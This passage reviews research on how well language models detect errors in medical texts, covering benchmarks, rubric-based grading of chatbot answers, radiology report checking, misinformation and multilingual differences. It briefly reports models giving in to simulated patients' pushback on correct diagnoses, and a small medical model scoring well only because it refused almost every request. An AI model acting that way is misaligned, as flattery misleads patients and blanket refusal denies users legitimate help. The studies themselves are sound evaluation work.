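Ahmed and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the need to reason across several sentences. In the chest tube example, a man has a stab wound in the left side of his chest and moderate difficulty breathing. The left side of his chest sounds dull when tapped, his oxygen saturation is 94% and his blood pressure is 95/57. In the wrong version, the next best step is to open his chest. Surgeons do that for some stab wounds, so the sentence is plausible on its own. To reject it, a model has to infer from the dull sound that blood has probably collected around the lung, and from his oxygen saturation and blood pressure that he is stable enough to try a tube first.

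By contrast, a pharmacotherapy error from the same collection appears in a note about a man with severe pain in his big toe. The note states that colchicine, a gout drug, works by stopping the kidneys from reabsorbing uric acid. Colchicine actually acts on microtubules, which are part of a cell's internal skeleton. The sentence is false for any patient, so a model can reject it without reading the rest of the note.

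This explanation is plausible, and Ahmed and colleagues describe a case in which o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, missed a recommendation that conflicted with earlier measurements of the patient's circulation. Their count of mistakes is less convincing. They report 148 "near misses" by GPT-4.1, which they describe as picking a sentence next to the right one. But their results by error type imply that GPT-4.1 flagged a real error and named the wrong sentence in at most about 32 texts, so most of the 148 can't fit that description.

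Management errors may also be hard to detect because the wrong step is often just second best, whereas a diagnosis of homocystinuria in a patient with gout is simply wrong. In one text, the error was a stool test for a woman who needed an endoscopy according to the answer key. The test is at least defensible, and one of the two doctors who read the text accepted it. The doctors' scores also fit this explanation. They located only 60% and 63% of management errors, but they should have a clear advantage over the models if the only obstacle were connecting facts across a note.

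GPT-5 located more of these errors than either doctor, which doesn't fit well with Ahmed and colleagues' conclusion that models trail clinicians where an error takes more reasoning. That conclusion holds for GPT-4.1, but for GPT-5 it depends on how well one doctor corrected the errors. On a scale from 0 to 1 for similarity to the reference correction, the second doctor averaged 0.67 on management errors, GPT-5 0.53 and the first doctor 0.35. Valid corrections score lower on this scale if they differ from the reference, and there is often more than one reasonable way to manage a patient.

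### Rarer types in *MedErrBench* and MedFact

*MedErrBench* adds five error types to MEDEC's list, including anatomy and epidemiology. An anatomy error might put an organ in the wrong body cavity, and an epidemiology error might claim that one cancer is more common than another when the reverse is true. *MedErrBench* reports that no type was consistently hard for all the models, which were mostly from 2024 and 2025. Among the small models, Llama 3-8B did worse on management errors in Arabic, and Qwen2.5-7B struggled mainly with anatomy, causal organisms and diagnosis.

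The collection was published without scores for each error type, and it is too small to reveal most differences between types. A model could do very badly on the rarer types without anyone noticing. In English, diagnosis, management, physiology and pharmacotherapy account for 96% of the errors. If the English test set has the same mix, only about four of its 104 errors belong to the other six types. In Arabic, causal organism errors make up 1.9% of the total, or about one of the 53 errors in the test set.

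MedFact's eight types cover a wider range of problems, because its texts include articles and forum posts as well as medical cases.

| Error type | Texts | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 557 | 53% | Wrong mechanisms, treatments, doses or normal ranges |
| Terminological | 236 | 22% | Wrong, obsolete or mistranslated medical terms |
| Temporal | 119 | 11% | Steps, stages or events in the wrong order |
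| Citation and sourcing | 38 | 4% | Invented or misreported sources |
| Biased content | 37 | 3% | Stereotypes in diagnosis or treatment advice |
| Other medical | 34 | 3% | Missing safety warnings, flawed reasoning, misstated risks |
| General factual | 24 | 2% | Mistakes about history, geography or basic science |
| Other non-medical | 13 | 1% | Legal or ethical problems, hidden advertising, incoherent text |

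He et al. present results by error type only in a radar chart and don't discuss which types are harder. The three largest types have enough texts for a useful comparison, but the conceptual type is very broad. It includes an article that gives the wrong cause for a disease and one that tells readers to take a drug four times a day instead of once. A model could miss every wrong dose and still do well on conceptual errors as a whole. MEDEC has a similar problem because its pharmacotherapy type combines wrong doses with wrong drugs.

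### Errors that leave a chatbot's score unchanged

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, treated wrong doses as a separate type of error, though in a different kind of test. They took answers that OpenAI's o3 had written to health questions, had another model plant one error in a copy of each answer, and compared the scores of the two versions. A grading model scored the answers by awarding or deducting points using a rubric, which is a checklist of things a good answer should include or avoid. The model wasn't asked whether the answer contained an error. Developers use such scores to compare medical chatbots, and sometimes to train them, so an error that doesn't lower the score can easily go unnoticed.

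The questions came from OpenAI's HealthBench and HealthBench Professional benchmarks and from LiveMedBench, a benchmark of clinical cases collected from the web. Two models first had to agree that an error type suited the answer. A dosage error, for example, needs an answer that mentions a drug. A program then checked that the rest of the answer was unchanged, and another model checked that the error was present and could matter to a patient. This produced 6,344 pairs with 13 types of error.

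Five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist reviewed 117 of the HealthBench pairs, nine for each type. Two of them looked at each pair, with the changed words highlighted, and judged whether the change could affect the patient's diagnosis or management. They answered yes in 80.3% of the 234 reviews. The table shows the share for each type.

| Planted error | Example | Reviews saying it could change care |
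|---|---|---|
| Dosage error | 2,000 mg of paracetamol for a mild headache | 100% |
| Threshold error | A blood pressure target of 135/85 in place of 130/80 | 100% |
| Under-triage | Telling someone with chest pain to wait a few hours | 100% |
| Missed contraindication | Isotretinoin, an acne drug, for a pregnant patient | 94% |
| Treatment error | Recommending bowel surgery against the evidence | 94% |
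| Omission | Leaving out an instruction or safeguard | 94% |
| Wrong diagnosis | Attributing stomach pain to diabetes | 78% |
| Additional diagnosis | Adding a possible second lung disease without tests | 72% |
| Over-triage | Treating a tension headache as a possible stroke | 72% |
| Overconfidence | Calling a possible cancer definite | 67% |
| Overgeneralisation | Extending a finding about severe depression to all depression | 67% |
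| Failure to seek information | Deciding without asking for details that matter | 56% |
| Evidence fabrication | Citing a study that does not exist | 50% |

Each percentage is based on only 18 reviews, so small differences mean little. The two reviewers gave the same answer for 69.2% of the pairs. They disagreed most about errors that add something without contradicting the rest of the answer. In one answer about hair transplants, the planted error was an invented registry of over 15,000 cases, given as support for a correct success rate. A physiotherapist thought this would not change the patient's care, but a doctor thought it could, because the patient might agree to surgery because of evidence that doesn't exist.

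On all three benchmarks, the most common result was a tie, meaning the planted error did not change the score. Some altered answers scored higher than the originals. Counting each tie as half a win, the original won 59.9% of HealthBench pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The figure for HealthBench Professional was close to 50%, perhaps because its rubrics average about two criteria per question, compared with 11 in HealthBench. Ties were also the most common result when two other models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2, graded a similar set of HealthBench pairs.

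The HealthBench rubrics favoured the original in most pairs for only three of the 13 error types, and for six types the preference could have been due to chance. Rubrics often covered under-triage and treatment errors. Dosage and threshold errors were among the least well detected, even though every reviewer judged they could change a patient's care. In one example from the paper, multiplying a safe dose by a hundred made no real difference to the score.

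These errors are missed mostly because of the rubric, not the grading model. If a rubric awards points for recommending paracetamol but doesn't state a dose, it doesn't direct the grader to check the dose in the answer. Rubric writers can predict that an answer about chest pain should mention calling an ambulance, but they can't list every wrong number or made-up study that a chatbot might produce.

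In a separate experiment, Farrow and colleagues tested how much it helps to name specific facts in a rubric, using pairs of correct and false answers from an existing collection, MedHallu. With the facts named, GPT-4.1 put the correct answer ahead in 79% of the 195 hardest pairs, again counting ties as half. When they removed the criteria that named a fact, this fell to 66%, and ties rose from 4% to 39%. The conditions were favourable because the model that wrote the rubrics had seen most of the research abstract behind each correct answer.

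Grading by general criteria can even favor false answers. With a rubric that covered only broad qualities such as accuracy, relevance and completeness, the small model Qwen3-14B scored the false answer higher in 47% of the hardest pairs and the correct one higher in 26%. Farrow and colleagues note that the false answers tend to be confidently wrong, which apparently raises their scores on criteria unrelated to facts.

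Telling the grader which kinds of error to look for helped it detect some types. Given a criterion for each type, it caught 91% of the fabricated evidence, 86% of the over-triage and 62% of the treatment errors in a sample of HealthBench answers. But it also flagged real studies as invented, particularly ones published after its training data ended. This would be a constant problem for a medical publisher that covers new research.

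### Checking one claim at a time

Farrow and colleagues also tried a checker that doesn't need a rubric. It splits an answer into separate claims, searches the web for each one, and judges whether the results support it. They ran it on 380 HealthBench pairs in which the rubric had given both versions the same score, so the rubric had missed all of these errors.

The checker extracted the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of the pairs and flagged it as unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of all the planted errors. It did best on fabricated evidence, wrong doses and additional diagnoses, which a rubric writer can hardly anticipate. A wrong dose suits this method because it is a short, definite claim that can be checked against a reference source.

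The checker also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified those answers, so some of the flags may have caught real mistakes by o3. But the more claims a text contains, the more chances such a checker has to raise a false alarm. If the planted error and the rest of the answer triggered flags independently, the checker would flag about 90% of the altered answers, compared with 55% of the originals. GPT-5 had similar rates on the full MEDEC test set, flagging 96% of the wrong texts and about 55% of the correct ones. Checking claims separately therefore seems to change which errors a checker catches more than it reduces over-criticism.

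### Omissions and additions

The claim checker cannot detect omissions, because a missing warning leaves no claim to look up. Farrow and colleagues therefore ran it only on the 11 error types other than omissions. The usual error-detection format has the same limitation, since it requires the model to point to a wrong sentence or phrase.

Omissions matter as much to patients as many false statements do. In 94% of their reviews, clinicians judged that the planted omissions could change a patient's care, the same share as for missed contraindications and treatment errors. Farrow and colleagues also cite research from 2026 in which model judges failed to identify incomplete answers.

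A model checking a text without a rubric has a fair chance of catching a false addition, because it can compare each statement with its medical knowledge. Omissions are harder to catch, because the model must first work out what the text should contain. With a rubric, roughly the opposite is true. If the rubric lists a warning about use in pregnancy, a grader can easily notice that the warning is missing, but it will probably overlook an extra diagnosis that isn't in the rubric.

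Simply asking a model to look for omissions could easily lead to more false alarms, because almost any medical text leaves out something that a doctor could reasonably have included. Whether an omission counts as an error depends on who the text is for. For example, a leaflet for patients may need a pregnancy warning that a note from one specialist to another can leave out.

A fair test of omissions would use matched pairs of texts that differ only in whether an important warning is included. Farrow and colleagues have already built such pairs but scored them only with rubrics. Giving a model each version separately would show whether it can detect a dangerous omission without also flagging the complete text.

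## Differences between medical specialties

A model that checks articles on internal medicine well could still do badly on psychiatry or eye disease. Testing this would require many texts from each specialty. MedFact covers 13 specialties, but most have too few texts to compare. The most detailed evidence on a single specialty comes from separate studies of radiology reports.

### Thirteen specialties in MedFact

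Of MedFact's 2,116 texts, 1,156 cover internal medicine, 240 obstetrics and gynaecology, and 231 surgery. The other ten specialties average about 49 texts each. He et al. plot results by specialty in a radar chart, but their text doesn't give the scores or discuss which specialties were harder.

Any ranking of specialties with few texts would be unreliable. If a model judges 34 of 49 texts correctly (69%), the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 80%, so the model could be barely better than guessing, or better than the medical professionals, who averaged 76% across the whole collection. At the same accuracy on the much larger set of internal medicine texts, the margin of error would be less than three percentage points.

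Comparing ten small groups at once makes large chance differences more likely. If a model had a true accuracy of 70% in all ten specialties, its best and worst scores would still typically differ by about 20 points. Reliably detecting a real gap between 70% and 80% would take roughly 290 texts from each specialty, and only internal medicine has that many.

MedFact's filters may also have hidden some differences between specialties. The first filter discarded overly specialised texts, where rare knowledge would matter most. If the models had found one specialty much easier than the others, hard-case mining should have removed more of its texts. He and colleagues describe the final mix of specialties as consistent with that of the original 27,116 texts, which faintly suggests that no large specialty was far easier than the rest.

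### Planted errors in radiology reports

A radiology report is a radiologist's written account of a scan. It usually has a findings section, which describes what the scan shows, and an impression, which gives the conclusion. In the three main studies, the models received only this text, not the scan.

Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, took 256 German reports from one hospital and translated them into English. They made four copies of each report and inserted a different type of error in each copy, producing 1,024 texts. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in late 2024, then checked the texts without worked examples. The table combines the results for CT, MRI and X-ray reports.

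| Planted error | Example | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong location | A brain lesion moved from the right side to the left | 68% | 52% |
| Impossible finding | Calcifications made of metal | 41% | 31% |
| Inconsistent diagnosis | A stable cancer described as progressing | 79% | 67% |
| Unsuitable recommendation | An urgent scan after a normal result | 78% | 66% |
| All types | | 66.5% | 54.0% |

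Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues conclude that the models are better at detecting errors that follow a pattern, such as a recommendation that contradicts the findings, than errors that require medical reasoning to spot. They are most concerned that the models miss impossible findings, because a trained radiologist would spot these quickly. That seems plausible for metal calcifications, but the study did not test any radiologists.

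The models also never saw the original reports, so the study has no false-alarm rate, but its design suggests a rough upper limit. The four copies of a report differ only in the planted error, so a model that flags a report for some other reason should flag all four about equally often. GPT-4.1 flagged 41% of the reports with impossible findings, so it would probably have flagged no more than about 41% of the originals. For Llama, the limit is about 31%.

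Some of the flags on impossible findings may have been unrelated to the planted error. After flagging a report, the model had to name the type of error. GPT-4.1 named the right type for 180 of the 199 unsuitable recommendations it flagged, but for only 32 of the 106 impossible findings. In the other 74 cases, it may have objected to a different sentence or found the planted error but put it in the wrong category.

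### Real errors from routine work

In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested models on mistakes that radiologists at a hospital in Wenzhou had made in their daily work. The researchers started with 4,480 reports that staff had later modified and kept 1,363. Eight models checked 1,263 of these, which contained 1,431 errors. The prompt described five types of error (omissions, additions, semantic errors, wrong locations and others) and included worked examples.

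DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, caught 89% of the errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 85%, and GPT-4, the oldest model, caught 65%. All eight models did best on wrong locations, catching 85% to 96% of them, and worst on additions, catching 47% to 81%. The models caught errors that could mislead a clinician about as easily as trivial ones.

The two best models and eight people, two in each of four groups, then checked a separate set of 200 reports. Half of the reports had no errors, and the other half contained 120 errors in total.

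| Reader | Errors detected | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% | 4% |
| Senior radiologists | 78% | 0% |
| Junior radiologists | 80% | 1% |
| Non-radiologists | 66% | 13% |
| Non-physicians | 38% | 17% |

Both models performed about as well as the radiologists, and their false-alarm rates were far lower than GPT-5's 55% on MEDEC. The task probably explains much of this difference. The prompt limited the models to defined types of error and instructed them not to modify the report's contents, so they were unlikely to flag debatable clinical decisions.

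DeepSeek-R1 had an advantage because its suggestions were used to make the answer key. A junior radiologist marked the errors first, language models including DeepSeek-R1 flagged more, and a senior radiologist made the final decision. The key could therefore include errors that only DeepSeek-R1 had flagged. However, the model also did well on 200 English reports, half of them with inserted errors. It caught 94% of those errors with a false-alarm rate of 5%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 93% with a rate of 4%.

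### Emergency reports

In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (April 2026), Shen, Wu and colleagues tested models on Chinese reports from emergency care. The errors included omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes, left-right confusion, and wrong dates or units. In the first round, five models checked 200 reports without worked examples. Half of the reports contained planted errors, 127 in total. DeepSeek-R1 did best but caught only 51% of the errors, and GPT-4o caught 33%.

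DeepSeek-R1 and the runner-up, xAI's Grok 3 from 2025, then checked 100 reports containing 64 errors, first without examples and then with six example reports in the prompt. Twelve radiologists checked the same reports, six as a comparison for each prompt, so the radiologists' results in the two columns below come from different people.

| Reader | Errors detected, no examples | Errors detected, with examples |
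|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61% | 84% |
| Grok 3 | 53% | 56% |
| Senior radiologists | 72% and 73% | 84% and 94% |
| Attending radiologists | 66% and 69% | 69% and 70% |
| Residents (trainees) | 36% and 41% | 52% and 53% |

DeepSeek-R1 caught 15 more errors overall with the examples than without them. Nine of these were omissions, of which it caught 3 out of 12 without the examples and all 12 with them. The examples may have clarified what the researchers meant by an omission more than they taught the model about medicine. It already caught 17 of 18 cases of left-right confusion without examples.

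The false-alarm rate is less certain. DeepSeek-R1 raised false alarms in 4 of the 100 reports when given no examples and in 5 when given some. In the first round, also without examples, it raised them in 33 of 200 reports, about four times the rate. When it checked 800 real reports that nobody had yet reviewed, just over half of those it flagged contained a true error.

Shen and colleagues also tried the version with examples on 100 reports from two other hospitals, half of which had failed quality control. DeepSeek-R1 caught 95% of the 60 errors, while an attending radiologist caught 72% and a resident caught 62%.

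### Why radiology results vary so much

GPT-4o caught 76% of the errors in the Wenzhou reports but only 33% in the first round on emergency reports. DeepSeek-R1 caught 89% and 51% in the same two tests. Both tests used Chinese radiology reports, so the gap must come largely from the prompts and the kinds of error. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (2026), a review, describes an earlier study in which GPT-4, an even older model, caught 83% of planted errors, compared with 89% for senior radiologists and 80% for less experienced ones. Because scores vary so much between tests, GPT-4.1's 66.5% doesn't show that newer models are worse at finding errors.

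Detecting an error depends heavily on whether it is apparent from the text itself. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, the findings mention a bone fragment in the left little finger but the impression puts it in the right, so a careful reader can catch the error without seeing the X-ray. If the radiologist had written "right" throughout, the report would have been consistent but wrong, and only someone with the image or other information about the patient could have caught the error. The same is true of a tumour that the radiologist overlooked.

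Zhou and colleagues excluded reports if confirming the error meant looking at the images again, if a radiologist had changed a mistaken diagnosis, or if the error was controversial. This removed 3,117 of the 4,480 modified reports, or 70%. DeepSeek-R1's 89% therefore applies only to the kinds of error found in the remaining 30%, and does not measure the share of all reporting errors a model can catch.

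Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues may have unintentionally planted some errors that no reader could detect. For example, they moved a brain lesion from right to left, which was detectable only if the report mentioned the side elsewhere. Two radiologists confirmed that each planted error was plausible and could affect care, but this doesn't establish that a reader could find it. MEDEC avoids this problem by requiring errors in hospital notes to contradict other parts of the note. Undetectable errors might help explain why GPT-4.1 caught 82% of the wrong locations in CT reports but only 49% in MRI reports. Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues suggest instead that the difference arises because CT reports use more standardised language.

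Giving the model the image as well is an obvious way to catch errors that are not visible in the text. The review cites a study of 898 reports that a commercial text-checking tool had flagged for left-right errors. A newer AI system judged 97.4% of them correctly from the text and 98.3% when it could also query the image, a difference of about eight reports. But the tool had selected these reports from their text, so few of them probably contained errors that were not visible there. The benefit could be much larger on unselected reports.

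### What could cause a gap between specialties

Radiology results are a poor guide to other fields, such as pharmacy or oncology, and the general collections contain little on these fields. MEDEC's test set has 57 errors involving drugs, but they come from cases across medicine. Nusrat's test of radiation doses and similar calculations covers only a small part of cancer care. If a model scored lower in one specialty than another, the gap could have at least four causes, and a hospital would need a different remedy for each.

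Models may detect fewer errors in some specialties because they have less knowledge of them, perhaps as a result of training data with fewer texts on rare diseases. Results from human readers in Zhou and colleagues' study suggest how a lack of knowledge might affect detection. Non-radiologists found 88% of the wrong locations, the same as junior radiologists. But they found only 59% of semantic errors, where a word is wrong for the context, compared with 83% for junior radiologists and 74% for senior ones. Each group had only two people, and there were fewer than 30 errors of each type. Still, specialist knowledge plausibly matters more for recognising a wrong term than for noticing that "left" has become "right". A model with little knowledge of a specialty could therefore score well there if most of the errors were contradictions like this.

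Medical information also goes out of date faster in some fields than in others. For example, advice on cancer drugs changes sooner than a description of the bones of the hand. He and colleagues don't report how many mistakes in each specialty came from models relying on outdated information. Giving a model current guidelines could help it avoid these mistakes, but not detect a left-right swap. The answer key can go out of date too. A newer model might flag advice that was correct when the annotators labelled it, and the benchmark would count this as a false alarm.

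A model's detection rate can differ between two specialties even if it is equally good in both, because the mix of error types may differ. Based on its detection rates for the planted radiology errors, GPT-4.1 would catch about 55% of a department's errors if half were wrong locations and half were impossible findings. It would catch 78% in another department if half were inconsistent diagnoses and half were unsuitable recommendations. This 23-point difference would come entirely from the error types. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare the same types of error in each specialty.

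The last possible cause is the format of the text. A radiology report often states the same finding in both the findings and the impression, so a model can detect an error by comparing the two. An encyclopaedia article may mention a drug's dose only once, so the model has to know the right dose to detect an error.

Format may matter within radiology as well. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3 on 95,582 real reports, in which errors were rare. The model's verdicts, which included the type of error, were wrong for 2.2% of spine reports and 0.3% of head reports. Spine reports were also the hardest at a second hospital. Wang and colleagues attribute this to complicated descriptions of worn joints and discs and to synonyms such as "osteophyte" and "spur". The rate might also be higher because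 spine reports contain more errors, or more of the kinds that are difficult for models.

Longer and more complicated reports seem harder for people too. Ten of the twelve radiologists in Shen and colleagues' study caught a smaller share of the errors in CT and MRI reports than in X-ray reports, as did DeepSeek-R1.

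## Clinical writing, lay writing and other languages

The same false statement can appear in a hospital letter, an encyclopaedia article or a forum post. Models seem to react to the kind of writing as well as to the error, but in most tests the errors also differ between kinds of writing. Comparisons between languages usually have the same weakness. MedFact is an exception, because He and colleagues translated it from Chinese into English to test two models on both versions.

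### Four writing styles in MedFact

He and colleagues sort the MedFact texts into four styles:

- Encyclopaedia-style texts are formal and structured, with specialist terms.
- Popular science articles explain medicine to lay readers in simpler language, often with a story and references to supposed experts.
- User-generated content comes from online question-and-answer platforms and is colloquial and anecdotal.
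- Fabricated misinformation is deliberately false or misleading. It uses exaggeration, selective data and conspiracy theories while imitating legitimate sources.

Models detected errors in fabricated misinformation better than in encyclopaedia texts. Their ability to locate errors varied less between styles. He and colleagues plot these results but do not give the scores in the text, so it is hard to say how big the differences are.

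They suggest that models have learned from web text that sensational writing is often false, and that tone therefore influences their verdicts. Tone is less useful for locating an error, because it runs through the whole text. But He and colleagues also describe the errors in misinformation as exaggerated and those in encyclopaedia texts as subtle. That difference could produce a gap in detection even if models ignored tone, because it takes less knowledge to reject a claim that a herb cures diabetes than to notice a slightly wrong normal range for potassium.

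The localisation results slightly favour the tone explanation, since blatant errors should be easier to locate as well as to detect. However, a sensational text may contain several phrases that a model could flag, and only the phrase the annotators marked counts as the error.

The gap could also come partly from differences in how many texts contain an error. Fabricated misinformation is false or misleading by definition, so presumably most of these texts contain one. That would raise F1, the measure He and colleagues mostly rely on. A model that always answered "error" would score 0.95 if 90% of the texts contained an error, and 0.67 if half did. A model like Gemini 2.5 Pro, which flags nearly everything, would therefore score much higher on misinformation without being any better at judging it. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the same imbalance would raise localisation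 scores too.

Whatever the cause, a publisher of health articles shouldn't rely on a checker that has been shown to work only on misinformation. He and colleagues warn that such a system may fail on encyclopaedia content without anyone noticing.

### Testing the same error in several styles

Researchers could separate the effect of tone from the effect of an error's subtlety by writing the same error, and its correct version, in several styles. For example, one error in MedFact is the statement that high blood pressure in patients with primary aldosteronism is usually mild. The false and correct statements could each appear in an encyclopaedia entry, a magazine article, a forum post and a sensational article, and a model could judge the eight texts separately.

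If the model flagged both the true and the false version more often in the sensational style, the style would have lowered its threshold for reporting an error. If it flagged only the false version more often, the style would have made the error easier to recognise. If neither rate changed, the gap in MedFact would more likely come from the errors themselves.

The rewriting would need careful checking. Sensational writing tends to turn "usually" into "always", which makes it a different error.

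### False advice in discharge notes and Reddit posts

A large study from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York closely resembles part of this test. Mahmud Omar and colleagues published it in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. HealthManagement's summary, *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, reports 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts. Mount Sinai's press release, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, mentions only nine models and over a million prompts.

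The false claims came from three sources. Two doctors took real discharge notes, which summarise a patient's hospital stay, and inserted one made-up recommendation into each. Doctors also picked 140 examples of health misinformation from more than 760 social media posts, and wrote 300 short clinical scenarios containing false information.

Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that, with the basic prompt, the models accepted 46.1% of the false claims in discharge notes but only 8.9% of those from Reddit. Acceptance was also low for the invented scenarios. Reuters put the overall acceptance rate at about 32% in *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026).

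The basic prompt asked the models to identify medically incorrect or fabricated information, so the task was close to error detection. Press coverage describes the models as "believing" false claims or passing them on, which could suggest that they repeated the claims during another task, such as summarising a note. The main difference from error detection is that every text contained false information, according to *Large language models and misinformation*, a Lancet commentary republished by the University of Nebraska Medical Center. The study therefore has no false-alarm rate, and a model that called every text false would have had a perfect acceptance rate of zero.

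The same model can accept many false claims with one prompt and set of texts and flag many correct texts with another. Google's Gemma 3-4B, a small model, accepted over 60% of the false claims. But when Zhang and Beheshti tested whether it could detect single errors, it flagged between 89% and 98% of the texts in each test set, including most of the correct ones.

Eyal Klang, who co-led the Mount Sinai study, said that for these models the way a claim is written matters more than whether it is correct. The gap between notes and Reddit posts doesn't establish this, because the two sources contained different claims. The notes advised, for example, drinking cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus or avoiding citrus before laboratory tests. The Reddit claims included one about rectal garlic and others that equated certain foods with prescription blood thinners. Many such myths have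 been popular long enough for rebuttals to be in the models' training data. A false recommendation is also only one sentence in a long discharge note, while a Reddit post is often mainly about the myth.

Another part of the study gives better evidence that wording matters, because the researchers also presented the same claims in prompts based on ten logical fallacies. When a prompt stated that many people supported the claim, acceptance fell by almost 20 percentage points, to about one in eight. Acceptance rose when the prompt cited a senior clinician's endorsement or warned of serious consequences if the claim were ignored, but neither change made a material difference for the Reddit posts.

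So the way a claim is presented can strongly affect a model's verdict. But the study didn't put true claims in the same prompts, so it can't show whether an appeal to popularity made the models more accurate or only more likely to reject any claim. The framings also changed what the user said about the text but left its style the same.

OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of false claims, the lowest share of any model that reliably answered. MediPhi, a small medical model, scored 0% only because it refused almost every request. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the leading models of 2026 may well do better.

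### Questions that rest on a false assumption

Lay people may ask a chatbot a question that assumes something false, such as how quickly an antibiotic will cure their flu. The model then has to notice the mistake without being told to look for one. In *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Pu and colleagues call the appropriate response "redirection", which means addressing the misconception first and then the patient's situation, rather than answering the question as asked.

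*Evaluating Large Language Models on Misconceptions in Multi-Turn Medical Conversations* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) tested whether models correct false assumptions in real conversations from AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified health professionals answer questions. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku corrected about 85% of the false assumptions in patients' first questions, but the rate fell to roughly 50% within two follow-up questions.

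Their dataset has 2,437 conversations, each with at least two follow-ups. In an earlier paper on the same dataset, *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), each model received the patient's questions one at a time, along with its own previous answers. In a second run, the researchers replaced those answers with the doctor's. If a model does better in this run, its own earlier mistakes must have contributed to its weaker performance in the first.

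Munnangi and Savage found that such mistakes explained much of the decline in correcting misconceptions, although the models still missed some even when given the doctor's answers. A long conversation may therefore be a worse place to check a medical claim than a new one, where the model has no earlier answer to build on.

The 85% doesn't measure how often models find a false assumption in a question that has none. Zhu, Chen and colleagues measured both rates in *Cancer-Myth*. None of the leading models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, corrected more than 43% of the false assumptions in questions about cancer. Better prompting raised the correction rate to 80%, but the model then reported a false assumption in 41% of the questions without one, so over-criticism is evidently a problem in conversations too.

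A patient may also insist on a wrong belief after the model has given the right answer. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (October 2026) had simulated patients push back against a diagnosis for three turns. MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, lost 17 percentage points of accuracy. The closed models lost about 12 points, roughly the same as the open-weight Qwen3.5-27B. The recent GPT 5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 gave in the least, but the losses suggest that even current models sometimes abandon a correct diagnosis because a patient disagrees.

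### MedFact in Chinese and English

When He and colleagues translated MedFact into English, both models they tested got a higher F1 for locating errors. The table adds the share of correct texts each model flagged, calculated from its precision and recall. The prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning.

| Model (both 2025) | Language | Errors located | Correct texts flagged | Localisation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
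| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Chinese | 88% | 94% | 0.622 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | English | 93% | 83% | 0.675 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-thinking | Chinese | 73% | 43% | 0.679 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-thinking | English | 85% | 58% | 0.700 |

He and colleagues conclude that models flag possible errors more aggressively in English. Doubao's results fit this conclusion. It located about 120 more errors in English but also flagged about 155 more correct texts, so its higher F1 may reflect little more than a lower threshold for reporting an error. Gemini, however, located about 60 more errors in English and flagged about 110 fewer correct texts, so it seems to have got better at telling incorrect texts from correct ones.

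Some of Gemini's improvement in English may have come from hard-case mining, which probably kept many correct texts that Gemini had flagged in Chinese. The English texts were not selected for being difficult in English, so Gemini could have done better on them even if it were equally good in both languages. The mining also used Doubao.

Translation can also change an error, especially an error in terminology. An outdated Chinese term could be translated into the standard English one, or into one that is obviously wrong.

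### How often models flag texts in three languages

Zhang and Beheshti tested 15 open-weight models on texts in English, Chinese and Japanese. They classed a model as leaning towards "error" on a test set if it flagged at least 60% of the texts, and towards "no error" if it flagged fewer than 40%. Eight of the 15 changed category between test sets. The table shows how often five of the models flagged a text, averaged over the four settings of prompt and randomness.

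| Model | English (MEDEC) | English (*MedErrBench*) | Chinese (*MedErrBench*) | Japanese (MedRECT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 94% | 98% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 67% | 78% | 43% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 50% | 78% | 41% | 57% |
| Qwen 3-8B | 50% | 60% | 36% | 69% |
| UltraMedical 70B | 36% | 59% | 20% | 33% |
| Average of all 15 models | 67% | 78% | 58% | 71% |
| Texts that contain an error | 52% | 50% | 50% | 64% |

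Zhang and Beheshti describe the models' bias as language-dependent. The strongest support comes from *MedErrBench*, where all 15 models flagged a smaller share of the Chinese texts than of the English ones, with an average gap of 21 percentage points. But the Chinese texts aren't translations of the English ones, so the cases may have caused some of the difference. The average also differed by 11 points between the two English test sets. Four of the eight models that changed category, including Llama 3.1-70B and UltraMedical 70B, did so between these two sets.

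The Japanese results need a further adjustment because nearly two thirds of the Japanese texts contain an error. A good checker should therefore flag a larger share of them than of the texts in the other sets.

It would still be risky for a hospital to assume that a model behaves the same way in other languages as in English. Half of the English and half of the Chinese texts in *MedErrBench* contain an error. UltraMedical 70B flagged 59% of the English texts, which seems reasonable, but only 20% of the Chinese texts. Even if every flag was right, it missed 60% of the errors in Chinese.

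On average, the 15 models were about equally poor at telling a wrong text from its corrected version in every language. Their mean both-correct rate was 14% on the MEDEC and Chinese texts, 15% on the Japanese ones and 18% on the English *MedErrBench* texts. Individual models differed widely, though. UltraMedical 70B got both versions right in 44% of the English *MedErrBench* pairs but only 17% of the Chinese ones, while Alibaba's Qwen 3-32B did so in 31% of the English pairs and 32% of the Chinese ones.

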